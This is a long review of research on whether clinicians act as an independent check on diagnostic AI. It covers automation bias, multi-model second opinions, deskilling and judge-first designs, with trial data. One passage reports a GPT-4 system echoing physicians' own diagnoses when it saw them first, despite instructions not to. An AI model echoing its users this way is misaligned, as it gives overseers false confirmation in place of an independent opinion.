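*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) tested whether people make better decisions with these lists on three tasks, including recognising objects in photographs and emotions in text. People were more accurate with conformal lists than with fixed-length lists that contained the right answer equally often. They were also fastest with conformal lists on two tasks, but on the emotion task they were fastest with no list. These results don't establish that doctors would benefit in the same way.

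### Experiments with several opinions

Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, tested how a second opinion affects people who already have advice from a model. Online workers judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. In the first experiment, with 428 participants, some people also saw another person's opinion of every review. These participants followed the model less often, both when it was wrong and when it was right, and their overall accuracy did not change significantly. They also took longer and were more confident in their correct decisions. A second experiment with 516 people produced similar results, whether participants believed the second opinion came from a person or another AI model.

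Much of the trouble came from second opinions that contradicted the model when it was right. In a third experiment, with 336 people, some participants could ask for a second opinion. Those who did relied less on wrong advice without rejecting more of the right advice, but only when the second opinion usually agreed with the model. Clinicians may use disagreement better than online workers because they have more knowledge to judge who is right.

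*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) studied 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 real cases from a journal's image quiz. Some had no help. The others saw GPT-4's answer in one of three formats: a diagnosis alone, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

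| What radiologists saw | GPT-4's first answer right | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no help, in percentage points (95% interval) | How often they followed a wrong first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | 75% | +5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% | +2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

The model's list of possible diagnoses included the right one in 80% of cases, yet radiologists who saw the list did not do significantly better than those with no help. When the first suggestion was wrong, they usually chose it anyway, so listing alternatives did not make them more sceptical of the model's first suggestion.

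The comparison is somewhat biased against the list, because GPT-4's first answer was wrong more often in that format. On the cases where its diagnosis and explanation were equally good or bad in every format, radiologists with the list were right 95.8% of the time, and those who saw the reasoning 94.0%. But when Spitzer and colleagues included all the cases and adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right, radiologists with the list still did worse. All five diagnoses also came from one model, and a list that showed disagreement between several models might have a different effect.

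### Overload, favourites and extra tests

The opinions of 30 models can easily be too much for a clinician to read. In MEDLEY's demonstrator, the cases with the least agreement had an average of 32 different diagnoses, and one kidney case had 58 alternatives. Abtahi and colleagues suggest that clinicians should first see only the consensus and how uncertain it is, and open the other diagnoses when needed. The display would stay short for routine cases with high agreement.

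Showing only the consensus unless the doctor asks for more would reduce the reading, but it would also bring back much of the original problem. A minority diagnosis such as the regional model's would start out hidden, and a doctor convinced by the consensus has little reason to ask for it. In the sarcoidosis case, with its 95% agreement, the short display would show heart failure. Lu and colleagues' third experiment gives some support to opinions on request, but the people who benefited had chosen to ask. Abtahi and colleagues leave the question of when the full display helps to future research.

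Clinicians might also search the display for the diagnosis they already favour, and among dozens of suggestions they will often find it. Abtahi and colleagues, by contrast, argue that having to choose between conflicting answers keeps clinicians thinking and so counteracts automation bias, but they have not tested this.

The limited evidence gives some grounds for doubt. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts saw a model's classification of blood cells with an uncertainty score, and still agreed with the model in 12 of the 30 responses where it was wrong. They then read an explanation of the uncertainty, and in four instances their confidence rose because the explanation matched their own reasons for doubt. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), showing people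 an alternative beside the AI's suggestion did not reduce their reliance on wrong suggestions. The researchers suspect this was because the alternative was even worse, so people sensibly chose the better of two bad options. A second model that is usually wrong when the first is wrong would put clinicians in the same position.

Each extra diagnosis may prompt another test. Abtahi and colleagues count the genetic test in their invented case as an advantage, and it would be one if the man had the disease. But HIV or AIDS appeared 24 times in their models' answers across the 12 cases, although only one patient had relevant risk factors. If doctors followed up one minority suggestion for each of 1,000 patients and 2% of the suggestions were right, 20 patients would gain a diagnosis and 980 would have a test for a disease they did not have. That may be acceptable for a blood test, but much less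 so for a biopsy.

Abtahi and colleagues say that clinicians should treat doubtful suggestions as hypotheses to check, but they do not estimate how much work the checking would take. They call for clinical studies that compare doctors using MEDLEY with those using one model and those using none. Those studies would need to count the tests each group ordered as well as its correct diagnoses.

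## Is a clinician who sees the model's answer an independent check?

In the usual human-in-the-loop design, the model gives its answer first and a clinician then accepts or overrules it. The design relies on the clinician to catch the model's mistakes. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (2024), a joint statement by five radiology societies, notes that recent studies cast doubt on whether radiologists and models catch each other's errors.

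### From one clinician to many

Suppose a model misses 10% of cancers, a clinician working alone also misses 10%, and their misses are unrelated. If the hospital investigates whenever either of them suspects cancer, it misses only 1% of cancers. Now suppose the clinician sees the model's answer and accepts half of its misses without further thought. Of every 100 cancers, the model misses ten. The clinician accepts five of those wrong answers and judges the other five cases unaided, missing a tenth of them. The hospital then misses 5.5% of cancers.

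In general, if the model misses a share m, the clinician alone would miss a share h, and the clinician adopts a share a of the model's answers on sight:

share that both miss = m × [a + (1 − a) × h]

The clinician's overall accuracy may not reveal the problem. If the clinician also adopts half of the model's correct answers, they miss only 5% of the cancers that the model found, but 55% of those that it missed. Overall, they miss 10% of cancers, the same as they would have missed alone. A better model can even raise the clinician's accuracy while the review becomes a weaker check. If the model misses only 5% of cancers, the clinician's own miss rate falls from 10% to 7.5%, but 2.75% of cancers are missed by both, compared with 0.5% if the clinician had judged independently.

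Clinicians who use the same model also start to make the same mistakes as each other, even if they work in different hospitals and never speak. The figures below are based on the assumption that each clinician adopts the same share of the model's right and wrong answers.

| Share of the model's answers adopted on sight | Cancers missed by the model and one clinician | Missed by two clinicians | Missed by three clinicians |
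|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Half | 5.5% | 3.25% | 1.7% |
| 80% | 8.2% | 6.8% | 5.5% |
| All | 10% | 10% | 10% |

When clinicians adopt 80% of the model's answers, two clinicians both miss 6.8% of cancers and three all miss 5.5%, the same rates as for two and three models in the earlier example of easy and hard cancers. Here, though, a cancer is hard for every clinician who uses the model because the model missed it. Even when clinicians adopt only half of the model's answers, the correlation between any two clinicians' misses is 0.25, so by the formula for the effective number, no panel of them is equivalent to more than four uncorrelated clinicians.

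The table also assumes, optimistically, that clinicians' unaided misses would be unrelated to the model's. If clinicians struggled with the same cancers as the models in the earlier example, the model and a clinician who never saw its answer would still both miss the same 6.8% of cancers. If the clinician adopted half of the model's answers, this would rise to 8.4%. Automation bias adds less harm in that case because the review offered little protection even without it.

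### Radiologists shown wrong answers

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with help from what they believed was an AI system. Each mammogram came with a suggested category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong | Difference, in points |
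|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were right, so experience mattered mainly when the system was wrong. In those cases, even the very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly.

These results give a rough estimate of the share of suggestions that radiologists adopted on sight. Radiologists who adopt a suggestion are right only if it is right, and those who ignore it are equally accurate whether it is right or wrong, so the difference between the two columns is the share adopted. That share is about 60% for inexperienced radiologists and 37% for very experienced ones. The estimate assumes that the two sets of mammograms were equally hard and that radiologists either adopted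 a suggestion completely or ignored it.

The experiment is weaker evidence about everyday practice. Sánchez (2026) points out in a review of the field, *Augmentation or erosion?*, that the AI system was simulated, that its error rate of 12 in 40 is far above that of systems in clinical use, and that the readings had no consequences for patients. The frequent errors might have made the radiologists more suspicious than they would be in a clinic, while the lack of consequences might have made them less careful.

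An eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes is closer to the arithmetic because it measured missed cancers with and without the model. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations both ways. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% alone and 39% with the AI's prompts. If they accepted some of the AI's misses without checking and read the other cases as usual, they accepted about 45% of the misses. The study was small, and its examinations were deliberately chosen to include many AI errors. But it suggests that the example's assumption of one half is plausible.

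Misses may be particularly hard to catch because the model leaves no mark on the image for the radiologist to question. A radiologist can examine a region that the model has marked and decide it is harmless, but to find a cancer that the model has missed, they must search the whole image as carefully as they would without the model.

People also defer to other people. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert. A second doctor who has read the first doctor's conclusion may therefore be no more independent than one who has read the model's.

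### Do explanations help clinicians spot errors?

If a model based its answer on the wrong part of an X-ray, showing the clinician which part it used might reveal the mistake. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Participants reviewed descriptions, chest X-rays and laboratory results for patients with acute respiratory failure, and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

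Each participant judged two patients without AI and six with it. Three of the six came with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a systematically biased one. The researchers randomly assigned about half the participants to see explanations as well. Without AI, participants were right in 73.0% of their judgements.

| Predictions shown | Change in accuracy without explanations, in points (95% interval) | Change with explanations, in points (95% interval) |
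|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased model, participants who saw explanations did 2.3 points better than those who did not, but the interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2, so explanations may have made no difference. Jabbour told The Hospitalist, a medical newspaper, that the explanations showed the biased model focusing entirely on areas of the X-ray unrelated to the patient's condition. She had expected participants to notice this and stop relying on the model.

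The drop was mainly in specificity, so the biased model mostly led participants to diagnose diseases that patients did not have. This makes the trial better evidence about false alarms than about misses. The large drop also does not show that participants followed wrong advice more readily than right advice, because they were right 73% of the time without help and so had more correct answers to lose than wrong ones to fix. On these figures, predictions shown without explanations would do more harm than good if more than about a fifth of them came from the biased model.

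The trial was online, and its participants were younger than average. Some may have lacked the background to interpret the explanations. But a widely used model with a built-in bias would reach similar clinicians in every hospital that bought it, and the trial gives little reason to expect that this kind of explanation would help them notice the bias.

Explanations may do just as little when a clinician has already made the same mistake as the model. Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, describe work by Rosenbacke and colleagues on "false confirmation", in which a model agrees with a clinician's wrong first impression and the clinician looks no further. They report that this happens in an estimated 5% to 30% of clinical decisions, depending on how accurate the clinician and the model are, and that explanations did not meaningfully reduce it. The error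 would be especially likely if the model and the clinician struggle with the same cases, even if neither had influenced the other beforehand.

### Wrong advice from language models

Language models give advice in fluent prose, often with reasons. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomised trial of whether training protects doctors against bad advice of this kind. All 44 participants were doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on using such models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and were free to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the doctors were offered the original recommendations, and the other half were offered versions in which the researchers had inserted serious errors for three of the six cases.

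Doctors with the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those whose recommendations contained errors, an adjusted difference of 14.0 points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the difference on the other three was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did was probably larger.

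All the doctors in the trial had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether the course helped, only that it did not prevent the harm. Both groups also received recommendations, so some of the difference between them may come from good advice helping one group, and the trial does not show how far bad advice lowered the other's performance below its unaided level.

Language models may be hard to check partly because verifying a diagnosis can take as much work as making it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to a system more when its answers are harder to verify. Sánchez suggests this could explain why AI has helped more with finding things in images, where a clinician can quickly inspect a marked spot, than with open-ended diagnosis. No trial has tested that explanation directly.

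In a later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 AI-trained physicians judged six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. The rating was the average from three language models of different families. Physicians with these aids scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

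This is some evidence that different models can help clinicians check an answer without reading a long list of alternatives. But the physicians saw the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so the trial cannot separate their effects. The errors were also planted, and three other models are probably less likely to share a mistake that a researcher wrote than one that ChatGPT makes on its own.

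### Readers who resist, and readers who resist too much

Some clinicians reject wrong advice. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) had nine readers look for bulges in the brain's arteries on 20 scans, once with AI and once without. Where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI but in only 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

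Dratsch and colleagues found that even very experienced readers were vulnerable, so experience does not seem to protect readers reliably. The tasks differed, and 30 readings per group are too few to rule out a modest effect. The aneurysm result also concerns false alarms, so it is little evidence of whether experts would find what the AI missed.

Evidence from real consultations is also more reassuring than the experiments with planted errors. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) compared the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help with those of physicians who did not. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, and they did not differ significantly in history-taking, physical examination, diagnosis, test ordering or treatment plans. This makes wholesale copying unlikely, but it does not show whether the physicians noticed when the chatbot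 was wrong.

Other clinicians seem to ignore advice that would have helped them. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose difficult written cases with or without GPT-4, alongside their usual resources. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression or asked the model poor questions, but the trial did not measure which. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) cites a later GPT-4 trial that did find a modest improvement.

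Medical Economics reports a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of physicians and AI did no better than AI alone. It also describes algorithm aversion, a tendency to override a system's advice even after learning that the system is more accurate. Highly trained experts show this tendency most strongly. Algorithm aversion makes clinicians more independent of the model, but it also leads them to reject correct answers. A useful reviewer has to reject wrong answers more often than right ones, which is harder than being generally trusting or sceptical.

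AI assistance can still improve doctors' results on average. In two randomised trials that Sánchez reviews, doctors performing colonoscopies used software that marks possible polyps on the screen. Their adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom they found at least one precancerous growth, was 54.8% with the software and 40.4% without it in a trial of 685 patients, and 29.1% and 20.3% in a trial of 1,058 patients. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026) adds that more recent studies in routine practice have cast doubt on this benefit. Even a large benefit would not show that doctors catch the polyps the software misses, since most of the gain could come from polyps it marks.

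### Loss of skill

The best-known evidence that clinicians may get worse at working without AI also comes from colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced polyp-detection software. The study included only colonoscopies done without the software, in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after.

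The endoscopists found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before exposure to AI and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusted for other factors, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower after exposure.

The before-and-after design leaves room for other explanations. Sánchez lists changes over time, seasonal variation and changes in the mix of patients. Patient mix could matter a good deal, because age had a much stronger association with detection than AI did. HMP Global Learning Network reports that the odds of finding an adenoma were 3.6 times as high in patients aged 60 or over as in younger ones. The analysis adjusted for age and sex, but it could not adjust for unrecorded differences. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also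 warned against concluding that AI alone had reduced the doctors' skill.

Even if AI did cause the fall, the endoscopists may have lost vigilance without losing skill. Someone used to the software drawing a box around each polyp might search less actively without it, but might recover quickly once reminded. Three months of data cannot show whether the fall would last.

Other colonoscopy studies suggest the opposite. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that AI in early training improved the quality of trainees' later colonoscopies, but they compared only six endoscopists. An editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called the study's findings a reassuring signal. Software that points out polyps might teach a beginner what to look for while giving an expert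 less reason to search. The studies are too few and too different to settle this.

Khan (2025), a neurologist who trains doctors to read recordings of the brain's electrical activity, also worries about beginners. In *AI in clinical diagnostics*, he argues that trainees need to make their own mistakes and get feedback on them before they use AI. His essay draws on experience, not measurements, but his argument is plausible because a trainee who always sees the model's answer first may rarely find out what they would have missed.

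Loss of skill would weaken the review even if clinicians gave every case their full attention and never adopted the model's answer without checking it. In the arithmetic above, it raises h, the share of cancers that the clinician alone would miss. If a clinician who finds 90% of cancers lost about a fifth of that ability, a proportional fall similar to that in the Polish study, the clinician would find 71% and miss 29%. Clinician and model would then both miss 2.9% of cancers instead of 1%, even though their misses would still be unrelated. If the clinician also adopted half of the model's answers without checking them, both would miss about 6.5%.

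In a health system that relies on one model, clinicians' loss of skill would matter most when the model failed. If a faulty update forced hundreds of hospitals to switch it off in the same week, they would all depend on clinicians who were out of practice at working without it.

### What a human reviewer can be assumed to add

To estimate the combined miss rate of a model and a clinician, a hospital needs to know how many of the model's misses its clinicians catch when they can see the model's answer. It should not simply multiply the two separate miss rates. In the invented screening programme, reviewers like those in the eye-tracking study would find about four of the ten cancers the model missed, instead of seven.

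The figure will differ between tasks and between clinicians, so a hospital would do best to measure it. It could collect past cases that the model got wrong, mix them with ordinary ones, and have its clinicians read them with and without the model's output. Sánchez proposes monitoring how often clinicians override the model and testing their unaided skill, but says both proposals still need validation. The override rate is hard to interpret alone, because clinicians who never override the model may be deferring to it, or the model may be excellent.

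Without such a measurement, it seems reasonable to assume a reviewer who sees the model's answer will catch some of its misses, but perhaps only about half as many as they would catch without seeing it. A second reviewer who has seen the same answer will add less than the first, because misses that get past the first are more likely to get past the second. Explanations and a short training course do not justify a higher estimate.

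## Does it help to judge before seeing the model's answer?

Clinicians who see the model's answer may catch only about half of the misses they would catch alone. A hospital can try to protect their independent judgement by changing when the answer appears. Psychologists call such measures cognitive forcing functions, which are steps that interrupt quick, habitual thinking at the moment of decision. Other examples are a checklist or a compulsory pause before a diagnosis.

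### What each design protects

Four designs are common in the research. All of them let the clinician change the answer in the end, so none guarantees that the final diagnosis is independent of the model.

| Design | What stays independent of the model's answer | What does not |
|---|---|---|
| The clinician records a diagnosis, then sees the answer | The recorded diagnosis | The final diagnosis |
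| The answer appears after a delay | Any view the clinician forms while waiting, though nobody records it | The final diagnosis |
| The answer appears only on request | Diagnoses made without asking | Diagnoses made after asking |
| The clinician must give reasons before changing a recorded diagnosis | The recorded diagnosis | The final diagnosis, though changing it takes more effort |

Showing the answer on request has a drawback that is not in the table. Clinicians will probably ask when they are unsure, so the model will influence them most on difficult cases. A clinician who is confident but wrong may never ask, and then gets no check from the model.

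The effect of requiring written reasons depends largely on which decision clinicians must justify. Having to justify abandoning their own diagnosis makes it easier to keep it, while having to justify rejecting the model's makes it easier to accept that one. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) suggest requiring reasons for rejecting the model's diagnosis when findings are critical, much as judges explain departures from sentencing guidelines, but they did not test this.

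### Radiologists who kept their first answers

Fogliato and colleagues tested whether it matters when radiologists see the model's answers. They asked 19 veterinary radiologists to examine 40 X-rays of dogs and record whether each of 33 findings was present. Eleven saw the model's answers together with the image. The other eight recorded their own answers first, then saw the model's and could revise theirs. The researchers counted a finding as present if at least half of the 10 to 13 radiologists who had previously labelled the image had identified it.

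| | Model's answers shown with the image | Model's answers shown after a first judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that matched the model's | 91% | 89% |
| Flagged findings that radiologists marked as present | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy on clear-cut findings, model right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy on clear-cut findings, model wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Images on which radiologists found the model useful | 36% | 17% |

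Radiologists who judged first did slightly better when the model was wrong and slightly worse when it was right. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance in a group of 19. Overall accuracy was 90% for those who judged first and 91% for the others, but overall accuracy is a poor measure here because only 7% of the findings were present, so someone who marked every finding as absent would have scored 93%.

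The radiologists who judged first rarely changed their answers. They revised 70 of 10,560, or about 5% of those that differed from the model's. In 47 of the revisions they added a finding that the model had flagged, and in 18 they removed a finding that it had not flagged. Their final answers were therefore almost as independent as their first ones, but they gained very little from a model that outperformed them on most measures.

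Recording an answer first did not noticeably slow the radiologists down. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, though individuals varied so much that the study could easily have missed a difference. But those who judged first rated the model as less helpful for their speed, at 2.5 out of 7 compared with 4.2 in the other group.

The radiologists who saw the model's answers immediately also agreed with each other more than those who judged first. Their Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two readers, was 0.55, compared with 0.49. This would be expected if a shared model makes clinicians' judgements more alike. But on clear-cut findings where the model was probably wrong, the two groups had nearly the same kappa (0.37 and 0.35), so the study does not show that the model led radiologists to share its mistakes.

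Fogliato and colleagues suggest that reopening a finished case takes effort, which would make late advice easy to dismiss. *The Devil's Advocate*, a Hong Kong business school's summary of an experiment with 30 experienced rehabilitation physicians, offers a second explanation. When advice arrives after a judgement, any contradiction is obvious, and senior experts may see it as a threat to their professional standing.

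### Lay people who gave theirs up

Lay people seem to have the opposite problem. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 online participants photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI correctly identified that ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others either decided first and could then change their answer, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it.

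| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient chosen, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient chosen when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Wrong suggestion followed | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs recovered almost half of the accuracy that people lost when the AI was wrong, without reducing overall accuracy. The three designs did not differ significantly. If the people who decided first did about as well as the average for all three, they would have started with about 49% right and finished with 27%. They would then have abandoned nearly half of their correct first answers for a wrong suggestion, even after recording them.

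People also tended to do better when the AI was wrong if they were using a design they liked and trusted less. Forcing helped participants who enjoy demanding mental work more than it helped the others. When the AI was wrong, the share of them who got both the ingredient and its replacement right rose from 2% to 11% with forcing. Among the others it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance.

### A language model before or after the physician

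Physicians in a more recent trial fell between these extremes. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 American physicians up to six written cases to diagnose in an hour. The physicians used a version of GPT-4 instructed to analyse each case independently, compare its view with the physician's and comment on both. One group of 27 saw the model's opinion before giving their own. The other 43 answered first, pasted their answers into the system with the case, and then revised or kept them.

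Physicians who saw the model's opinion first scored 85% on average, and those who judged the case before seeing it scored 82%. The second group had scored 75% before they saw the model's opinion, and the model alone scored 87%. The difference between the 85% and the 82% could easily be due to chance (95% interval −1.7 to 7.6 points). But on the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the model's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). When a model is more accurate than its users, having them judge first can reduce their accuracy somewhat.

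When physicians answered first and then saw the model's opinion, their scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of 146 cases and fell in 12. Eleven of the 12 falls were by one point out of four. No group reconsidered the cases without the model, so some of the gains may have come from thinking again.

About 95% of each group said they would use the system in their daily work. Both groups had volunteered for a study of AI, which probably helps explain why they were much more enthusiastic than the veterinary radiologists.

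The model in the trial also tended to repeat the physician's diagnoses when it received them first, although it had been instructed to disregard them. In a sample of 58 cases, its list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in about 14 of the 29 cases where it had received them first, compared with one of the 29 where it had not. A physician who answers first may therefore get their own diagnoses repeated back instead of a second opinion. A hospital can avoid this by sending the model only the case, storing its answer, and adding the physician's view afterwards.

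### Counting right answers that turn wrong

Even if judging first does little for accuracy, it records the clinician's opinion before the model could influence it. Once the true diagnosis is known, the hospital can compare the clinician's first answer, the model's answer and the final answer for each patient. The figures below are for an invented hospital with 1,000 patients, where clinicians are right 80% of the time at first, the model is right 90% of the time, and their errors are unrelated.

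| Clinician's first answer | Model's answer | Patients | Patients with a right final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 720 | 720 |
| Right | Wrong | 80 | 48 |
| Wrong | Right | 180 | 108 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 20 | 0 |

The model helped on average, and final accuracy is 87.6%. But for 32 patients, the clinician switched from a correct diagnosis to the model's wrong one. The clinicians' first answers would have corrected 80 of the model's 100 errors, and their final answers correct only 48, so the number of patients whom both clinician and model get wrong rises from 20 to 52. Without the first answers, the hospital could not tell whether these shared errors came from cases that were hard for everyone or from clinicians adopting the model's wrong answers.

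The rate of harmful changes depends heavily on the denominator. The 32 patients are 3.2% of all patients, but 40% of those for whom the clinician was right and the model wrong. The second figure better measures how well clinicians resist bad advice, because fewer model mistakes alone would not lower it.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) measured such changes among 28 pathology experts. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with a model's estimate. Wrong advice overturned a right first answer at a rate of about 7%, similar to the 6% to 11% that an earlier review had found in other medical fields. Some of these changes may reflect ordinary variation between an expert's readings two weeks apart. Recording the first judgement minutes before showing the model's answer would reduce that problem.

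For estimates on a scale, researchers often calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (model's estimate − first estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates 40% tumour cells, the model gives 60% and the pathologist settles on 50%, the weight is 0.5. The weight is 0 if the pathologist ignores the model and 1 if they adopt its figure. The formula cannot be used when the first estimate equals the model's. Rosbach and colleagues fitted a statistical model instead, and found that the advice influenced the final estimate almost as much as the expert's own first estimate did. A weight of about one half can be reasonable, since averaging two independent estimates of similar quality is usually sensible. To find out whether the advice does harm, a hospital also has to check whether it moves clinicians' estimates closer to the truth.

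Department-wide averages can hide differences between staff. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (2026), a study of software that looks for collapsed lungs, cites evidence that junior doctors are the most vulnerable to wrong alerts but also gain the most from correct ones. It also reports a large gain among emergency specialists on subtle cases. Hospitals would therefore do well to count changes from wrong to right and from right to wrong separately for each level of experience.

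Changes from "suspicious" to "clear" are the hardest to assess, because a missed cancer may go undetected for years. But the log records which patients had their reading changed this way, so a hospital could recall some of them for another test.

### Kempt and Nagel's rule

A logged first judgement also shows when clinician and model disagree, and the hospital then needs to decide how to resolve the disagreement. Kempt and Nagel, in *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, propose a "rule of disagreement". The physician diagnoses first, and the machine then gives a second opinion. The physician may proceed if the second opinion confirms the diagnosis, but if it conflicts, another physician gives a third opinion.

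Their reason is partly moral. A human colleague who gives a second opinion can explain it and share responsibility for the result, while a machine cannot take responsibility and often cannot explain its answer. Under the rule, the machine can only bring in another person and never overturns a physician's diagnosis by itself.

The veterinary radiologists' behaviour suggests that some such rule is necessary, because clinicians who have already committed themselves to a judgement may not otherwise ask for help. When those who judged first identified a finding that the model did not flag, they wanted a colleague's opinion only 6% of the time, compared with 11% for those who saw the model's answers immediately. For critical findings, the figures were 9% and 22%.

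Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, object that the rule treats agreement as unproblematic. It misses cases where the physician and the model make the same mistake, which are the cases where a second opinion fails. The objection is stronger if the model has seen the physician's diagnosis, as in the trial by Everett and colleagues, because its agreement is then weaker evidence that the diagnosis is correct.

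Pozzi and colleagues also doubt that another physician will always resolve the disagreement. They imagine a 75-year-old patient with a small clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. The physician prefers to monitor the patient, while an AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners. A third opinion takes time the patient may not have, and the new physician might recommend yet another treatment. This objection is strongest for choices of treatment, where several options can be reasonable. Kempt and Nagel wrote their rule for diagnoses, which more often have one right answer.

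Kempt and Nagel concede that the physician can also consult the machine first and adjust the diagnosis to match. To prevent this, they suggest software that responds only after the physician has entered a diagnosis, along with an appeal to professional ethics.

The rule gives physicians a reason to look at the model's answer before judging, because only disagreement creates extra work. In the invented screening programme of 10,000 women, suppose the radiologist is as accurate as the model and their errors are unrelated. An equally accurate colleague, who has seen neither answer, settles the disagreements. If the radiologist judges first, the colleague has to read about 960 women's images, and the programme misses about three of the 100 cancers. If the radiologist looks at the model's answers first and adopts half of them, the colleague reads only about 480, but the programme misses about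 six. The department might take the lower workload and higher rate of agreement as signs that the system was working well.

### First judgements in a busy clinic

Judging first takes time, although how much is uncertain. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who answered first took an average of 688 seconds per case, against 631 for the others, a difference that could be chance. After the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the procedure, the gap grew to 92 seconds, or about 15%, and became statistically significant. Busy departments will be tempted to drop the step, possibly when clinicians need it most. Rosbach and colleagues found that experts relied more on the model's estimate when time was short. Under time pressure, wrong advice did not overturn right answers more often, but the resulting errors were larger.

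Some tools give their answer before the doctor can make a first judgement. Triage software moves scans with a suspected bleed or clot to the top of the radiologist's list, so the radiologist knows the model's answer before opening the image. Software for colonoscopy draws a box around a possible polyp while the doctor is still looking. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested a system that made suggestions during the consultation. The researchers expected the system to improve accuracy but also to lead physicians to submit more of its wrong diagnoses. A hospital could hide the reason for a scan's place in the queue, but withholding a polyp marker until the doctor has finished looking would defeat much of its purpose.

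First judgements can also become a formality. In the experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, every answer defaulted to "no" and every probability to 0%. About three-quarters of the probabilities stayed at 0%, and the researchers could not tell whether the radiologists were certain or had not bothered to move the slider. A form with no preset answer would require a choice, but it could not stop a clinician from entering "normal" for every patient and waiting for the model, or from asking a chatbot on a phone.

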